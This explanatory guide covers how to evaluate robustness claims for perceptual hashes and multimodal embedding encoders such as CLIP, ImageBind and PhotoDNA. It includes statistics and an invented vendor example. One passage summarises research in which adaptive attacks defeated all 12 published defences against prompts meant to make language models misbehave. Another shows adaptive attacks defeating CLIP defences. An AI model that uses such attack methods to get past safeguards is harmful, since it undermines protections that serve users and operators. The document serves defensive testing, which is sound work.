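Adversarial training also works on encoders. Singhi and colleagues describe and use a method by Schlarmann and colleagues for fine-tuning CLIP. It trains a new image encoder $E$ to give altered pictures the embeddings that the original encoder $E_0$ gives to the unaltered ones:

$$\min_E \sum_i \max_{\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert E(x_i')-E_0(x_i)\rVert_2^2 .$$

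The method needs no labels. It also keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones, so that existing programs can still use them.

Singhi and colleagues applied it to a detector of AI-generated pictures. Accuracy rose from 64.7 to 84.5 per cent on pictures with changes of up to 4 brightness levels, but fell from 71.1 to 64.4 per cent on unaltered pictures. The robust detector therefore did better on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones, which is strange because an effective attack should lower accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could still align a picture with a chosen target.

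Shared embedding spaces are especially hard to protect because even matching inputs are only weakly aligned. On ImageBind, a photo's average cosine is 0.29 with its own label (about 73 degrees) and 0.09 with an unrelated label (about 85 degrees). An attacker therefore has to turn the embedding by only about 12 degrees to bring a photo as close to the wrong label as photos typically are to the right one. Ordinary light edits already turn it by about 28 degrees, though not towards any particular label. A robust encoder would have to ensure that an attacker's changes move its embeddings less than light edits move ImageBind's.

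Certifying shared encoders is also difficult because no single limit on pixel changes corresponds to a change of meaning. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which changing colour values by more than 30 per cent of the full range leaves a picture recognisable, while a different change of less than 30 per cent turns it into another picture. They knew of no multimodal embedding in practical use that had certified robustness, and they expected adversarial training to reduce accuracy considerably. The networks in *CertPHash* are also small. Most of its tests used networks with about 3 million parameters, and its method for certifying against collisions could not handle even networks of that size.

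### Property-preserving hashing

Property-preserving hashing builds the guarantee into the hash function instead of training for it. The designer first chooses an exact test $P(x,y)$, which equals 1 if two pictures count as similar and 0 otherwise. A separate program, $\mathrm{eval}$, then has to work out the answer from the two digests alone. In these terms, the guarantee against evasion that Asghar and colleagues offer is that the chance of a wrong answer for similar pictures,

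$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{eval}(h(x),h(y))\neq P(x,y)\mid P(x,y)=1\big]$$

is negligible, where $h$ is the hash function.

An ordinary perceptual hash can't guarantee this, because similar pictures must have nearly identical digests, and theoretical results suggest that this requirement makes some errors unavoidable. A separate program avoids the requirement, but the digests must then contain enough information to calculate how far apart the pictures are, which is why they are so long.

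The method is also slow. In tests by Asghar and colleagues, each of the 1,000 blocks in a colour picture took 0.013 seconds when the scheme tolerated a 1 per cent change and 0.26 seconds when it tolerated 14 per cent. Processing the blocks one after another would take between 13 seconds and more than four minutes. If most of that time goes into comparing digests, checking one upload against 300,000 entries would take at least 44 days on a single processor. The work divides easily among many machines, but it would still be too much for a service with a billion uploads a day.

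Like most certificates, the guarantee doesn't extend to targeted collisions. For shared embedding spaces, a more basic obstacle is that nobody has an exact test on pixels for whether two inputs have similar meanings. An operator could apply property-preserving hashing to finished embeddings, but this would guarantee only that the vectors are compared correctly. If an attacker had already moved a picture's embedding next to the target's, the comparison would correctly report a match.

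## How to judge a claim that a matching or embedding system is protected

A figure such as "99 per cent resistant to attack" comes from a test of one kind of attack with one set of settings. A reviewer should settle the following questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later figures irrelevant.

1. **Which failure did the testers try to cause?** Targeted collisions, natural collisions and evasion need separate tests, because a system can resist one and not another. In black-box tests on PhotoDNA by Madden and colleagues, nearly every evasion attack succeeded at low thresholds, but no targeted attack did. For an embedding system, the reviewer should ask whether the attack had to produce a chosen result or just a wrong one.
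2. **What access did the testers have?** They need at least as much as a real attacker could get, including leaked copies, related public models and a realistic number of queries. Published success rates for targeted collisions on PhotoDNA range from zero, with a surrogate or 5,000 queries, to nearly 100 per cent, with the mathematical description by Deryck and colleagues.
3. **Did the testers know the defence and design the attack around it?** If not, the result covers only attackers who haven't heard of the defence.
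4. **Did they use the threshold that the service uses?** A looser threshold makes targeted collisions easier and evasion harder, so a vendor can improve either figure by changing it. Prokos and colleagues allowed 90 differing bits on PDQ, almost three times the recommended limit. Where an embedding system has no threshold, the testers should use its real list of labels or a collection of realistic size.
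5. **Did they measure ordinary accuracy with the same settings?** Nobody can evade a system that matches everything. In *Double Down on Defense*, the protected imitation of PDQ resisted every evasion attack but also matched every unrelated pair. The 2008 requirements behind PhotoDNA's claimed error rate covered both sides. As Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report, they also required a system to recognise at least 99 per cent of illegal images.

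### Testing with knowledge of the defence

A static test checks whether a fixed attack fails once the defence is in place, while an adaptive test lets the attacker change the attack to get around the defence. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), which concerns attacks that infer what data went into training, treats the adaptive test as the one that matters. In its experiments, a defence that looked effective against a naive attacker did much worse once the attacker adapted.

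In an adaptive test, the tester attacks the whole protected system, including the defence. If the defence involves randomness, the tester averages over many runs. If part of the defence blocks gradients, the tester replaces that part with a smooth approximation during the attack. Zhang and colleagues did this for JPEG compression and restored most of their attack's success.

The broadest recent evidence comes from defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompts that try to make a model misbehave. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks got past all 12 defences and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Against two of the defences, a fixed set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an adaptive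 search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

The 12 defences were not a random sample, so the result doesn't give a general failure rate. The researchers also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their attacks used text rather than images. But they describe the same pattern in image classifiers, where variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. They add that automated attacks work far better than human attempts on images, while people still often do better against language models. A reviewer of an image system should therefore ask for a well-designed automated attack before asking for a public hacking contest.

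*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) provides closer evidence for shared embedding spaces. It proposes a defence for CLIP that flips and rotates each photo and checks whether these edits move its embedding in a consistent direction. If they do, the defence infers a likely attack and shifts the embedding to counter it. Under a standard attack on six datasets, CLIP with this defence labelled 76.7 per cent of photos correctly. An adaptive attack that tried to avoid triggering the correction reduced this to 24.3 per cent, and one that triggered and exploited the correction reduced it to 7.2 per cent. Accuracy with an earlier defence fell from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent.

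The standard test had already given a warning sign, because the defended model correctly labelled 80.9 per cent of attacked photos across 13 datasets but only 60.2 per cent of unaltered ones. Su and Balogh found that the standard attack, which only pushes a photo away from its correct label, leaves a trace that the defence can use. When the attack aimed at a chosen wrong label instead, accuracy on six datasets fell from 81.4 to 35.4 per cent, even though the attack was not adapted to the defence. This targeted attack is closer to adversarial alignment, so its result is more relevant to most of the harms in a shared space.

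Some papers state that their attacker didn't know about the defence. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports that its defence raises CLIP's accuracy on attacked photos by 52 percentage points. The attackers had the model's weights but didn't know about the defence, and they changed each colour value by at most one brightness level. Larger changes can defeat a defence. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tested an earlier defence that combines CLIP's predictions for several edited copies of a photo. Accuracy with that defence fell to single digits when the attack could change values by up to 4 levels, and almost to zero at 16.

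*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) sets a reporting standard that a reviewer could ask any vendor to meet. Every figure it reports comes from tests with an attacker who knows the defence, and the paper identifies the one defence that its budget did not allow it to test this way.

### Reading small samples

Zhang and colleagues' hybrid attack on Amazon's Titan succeeded for 42 per cent of photos, or 21 out of 50. Another 50 photos would probably have given a somewhat different figure. An exact 95 per cent interval includes every true success rate $p$ for which 21 successes would not be surprisingly many or surprisingly few. Its lower end is the rate at which 21 or more successes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

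$$\sum_{k=21}^{50}\binom{50}{k}p^k(1-p)^{50-k}=0.025 .$$

This gives a lower end of 28 per cent, and the corresponding calculation for 21 or fewer gives an upper end of 57 per cent. A common approximation gives a slightly narrower range, 29 to 56 per cent. Halving the width of the range would take about four times as many photos.

For a test with no successes in $n$ independent trials, the limit of about $3/n$ comes from the rate at which that much bad luck would happen 5 per cent of the time:

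$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 30 trials, $p$ is 9.5 per cent, so an attack that works almost one time in ten could still have no successes in the test. The table uses the stricter two-sided interval, which raises this limit to 12 per cent.

| Test | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, hybrid attack | 21 of 50 | 28–57% |
| Titan, queries only | 15 of 50 | 18–45% |
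| ImageBind, white-box, standard alteration | 100 of 100 | 96–100% |
| PhotoDNA, black-box, according to the text | 17 of 30 | 37–75% |
| PhotoDNA, black-box, best variant in the tables | 27 of 30 | 73–98% |
| PDQ, black-box | 30 of 30 | 88–100% |
| PDQ or PhotoDNA, surrogate | 0 of 30 | 0–12% |
| Any one hash, one attack limited to 5,000 queries | 0 of 100 | 0–4% |

These intervals account for chance in the selection of pictures, but not for the possibility of a better attack. For example, the 12 per cent limit applies only to that surrogate attack, not to PDQ in general, because another attack matched all 30 pairs.

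Small samples are even more misleading for false matches, because their number grows with the length of the list. *Double Down on Defense* reports a false-match rate of 0.0 per cent for five of its eight protected hashes, based on 2,000 unrelated pairs each. By the rule above, the true rate could still be 0.15 per cent. At that rate, each innocent upload would falsely match an average of 450 entries in a list of 300,000.

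### Why random photos understate false matches

NeuralHash confuses faces far more often than other subjects, partly because its bits tend to be correlated on photos of faces. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured how often each pair of bits had the same value, which should be about half the time if the bits are independent. The share of pairs outside the range of 40 to 60 per cent was 0.22 per cent for photos without people, 14 per cent for faces and 48 per cent for heavily blurred faces.

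A random collection hides this problem because it contains few pairs of similar pictures. If a share $f$ of the test photos are faces, about $f^2$ of the test comparisons are between two faces. In a service where faces make up a share $g$ of uploads and $h$ of the stored list, that share is $gh$. Suppose 10 per cent of the test photos are faces, but 60 per cent of uploads and 80 per cent of the list are. Then 1 per cent of the test comparisons are between two faces, compared with 48 per cent in the real service. If nearly all false matches come from comparisons between two faces, the test understates the false-match rate by a factor of about 48.

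A reviewer should ask for a separate false-match rate for each type of content the service mainly handles, such as faces, screenshots or scanned documents, rather than accept one average over a varied collection.

### What researchers disclose and withhold

In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell a system's owner about a weakness before publishing it, so that the owner can check the finding and respond. The paper may then leave out details that would mainly help attackers.

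Prokos and colleagues informed Facebook and Microsoft about their 2023 attacks. They did not publish the design of any confidential algorithm. They kept their attack code private but intended to share it with reviewers and researchers on request. They planned to show the successful image pairs on a public website. They justified publication by pointing out that governments and companies were considering these hashes for encrypted services.

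Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel notified Apple and Microsoft. They named the public photos and hashing code they had used but withheld their own scripts, which legitimate researchers can request, subject to ethical review. They thought the results were unlikely to make companies stop scanning, and expected the main harm to companies to be reputational.

Deryck and colleagues went further in 2026 by publishing their mathematical description, but according to CyberInsider, the details of which attacks affect the deployed version remain private.

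Practice differs for embeddings. Zhang and colleagues released their code and models to help other researchers, and their ethics statement does not mention notifying Amazon. Anyone can rerun their attacks on open encoders, but Amazon has given no public confirmation like those from Apple and Microsoft.

A reviewer can ask a vendor which reports it has received, which results it reproduced and what it changed in response. If it has received none, that may only mean that outsiders have been unable to test the system.

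### The checklist applied to an invented claim

The company and figures in this example are invented. Halden Match sells a service that compares uploads with a customer's list of banned pictures. It advertises that the service "stops 99.8 per cent of adversarial attacks with zero false matches". A dating site with 50,000 banned pictures is considering the service.

According to Halden's test report, staff used a published attack to alter 500 banned pictures, with up to 1,000 queries for each, and one picture escaped detection. They counted a cosine similarity of 0.80 or more as a match, but the service normally requires 0.90. They also compared 10,000 pairs of unrelated holiday photos and found no matches. The service compresses each upload and then embeds it with a privately modified version of CLIP.

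The 99.8 per cent figure covers only evasion. The dating site also needs to know whether someone could alter an innocent profile photo to match a banned picture and get its owner's account closed, and Halden did not test that. The limit of 1,000 queries is unrealistic, because an attacker could prepare pictures on a public version of CLIP without querying Halden. The test was also static, because the published attack did not account for the compression step.

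Evasion is probably easier at the real service's threshold of 0.90 than at the test's 0.80, because a smaller alteration is enough to bring a banned picture below it. False matches should be rarer at 0.90, but 10,000 comparisons are far too few to show that they are rare enough. Even at 0.80, the result is consistent with a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 15 false matches per upload against this list. The test also used holiday photos, while the dating site handles mostly faces. Halden gives no figure for how many ordinary cropped or recompressed copies the service recognises at 0.90.

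The sample size of 500 is the smallest problem, since one escape in 500 gives an interval of roughly 0.01 to 1.1 per cent for the escape rate. Halden can fairly claim only that, at a looser threshold than customers use, the service caught 499 of 500 banned pictures altered by a static attack with few queries. Before buying, the dating site should ask for new tests at a threshold of 0.90, run by people who have the model and know about the compression. They should try both evasion and targeted matches, and measure missed copies and false matches on a large set of profile photos.
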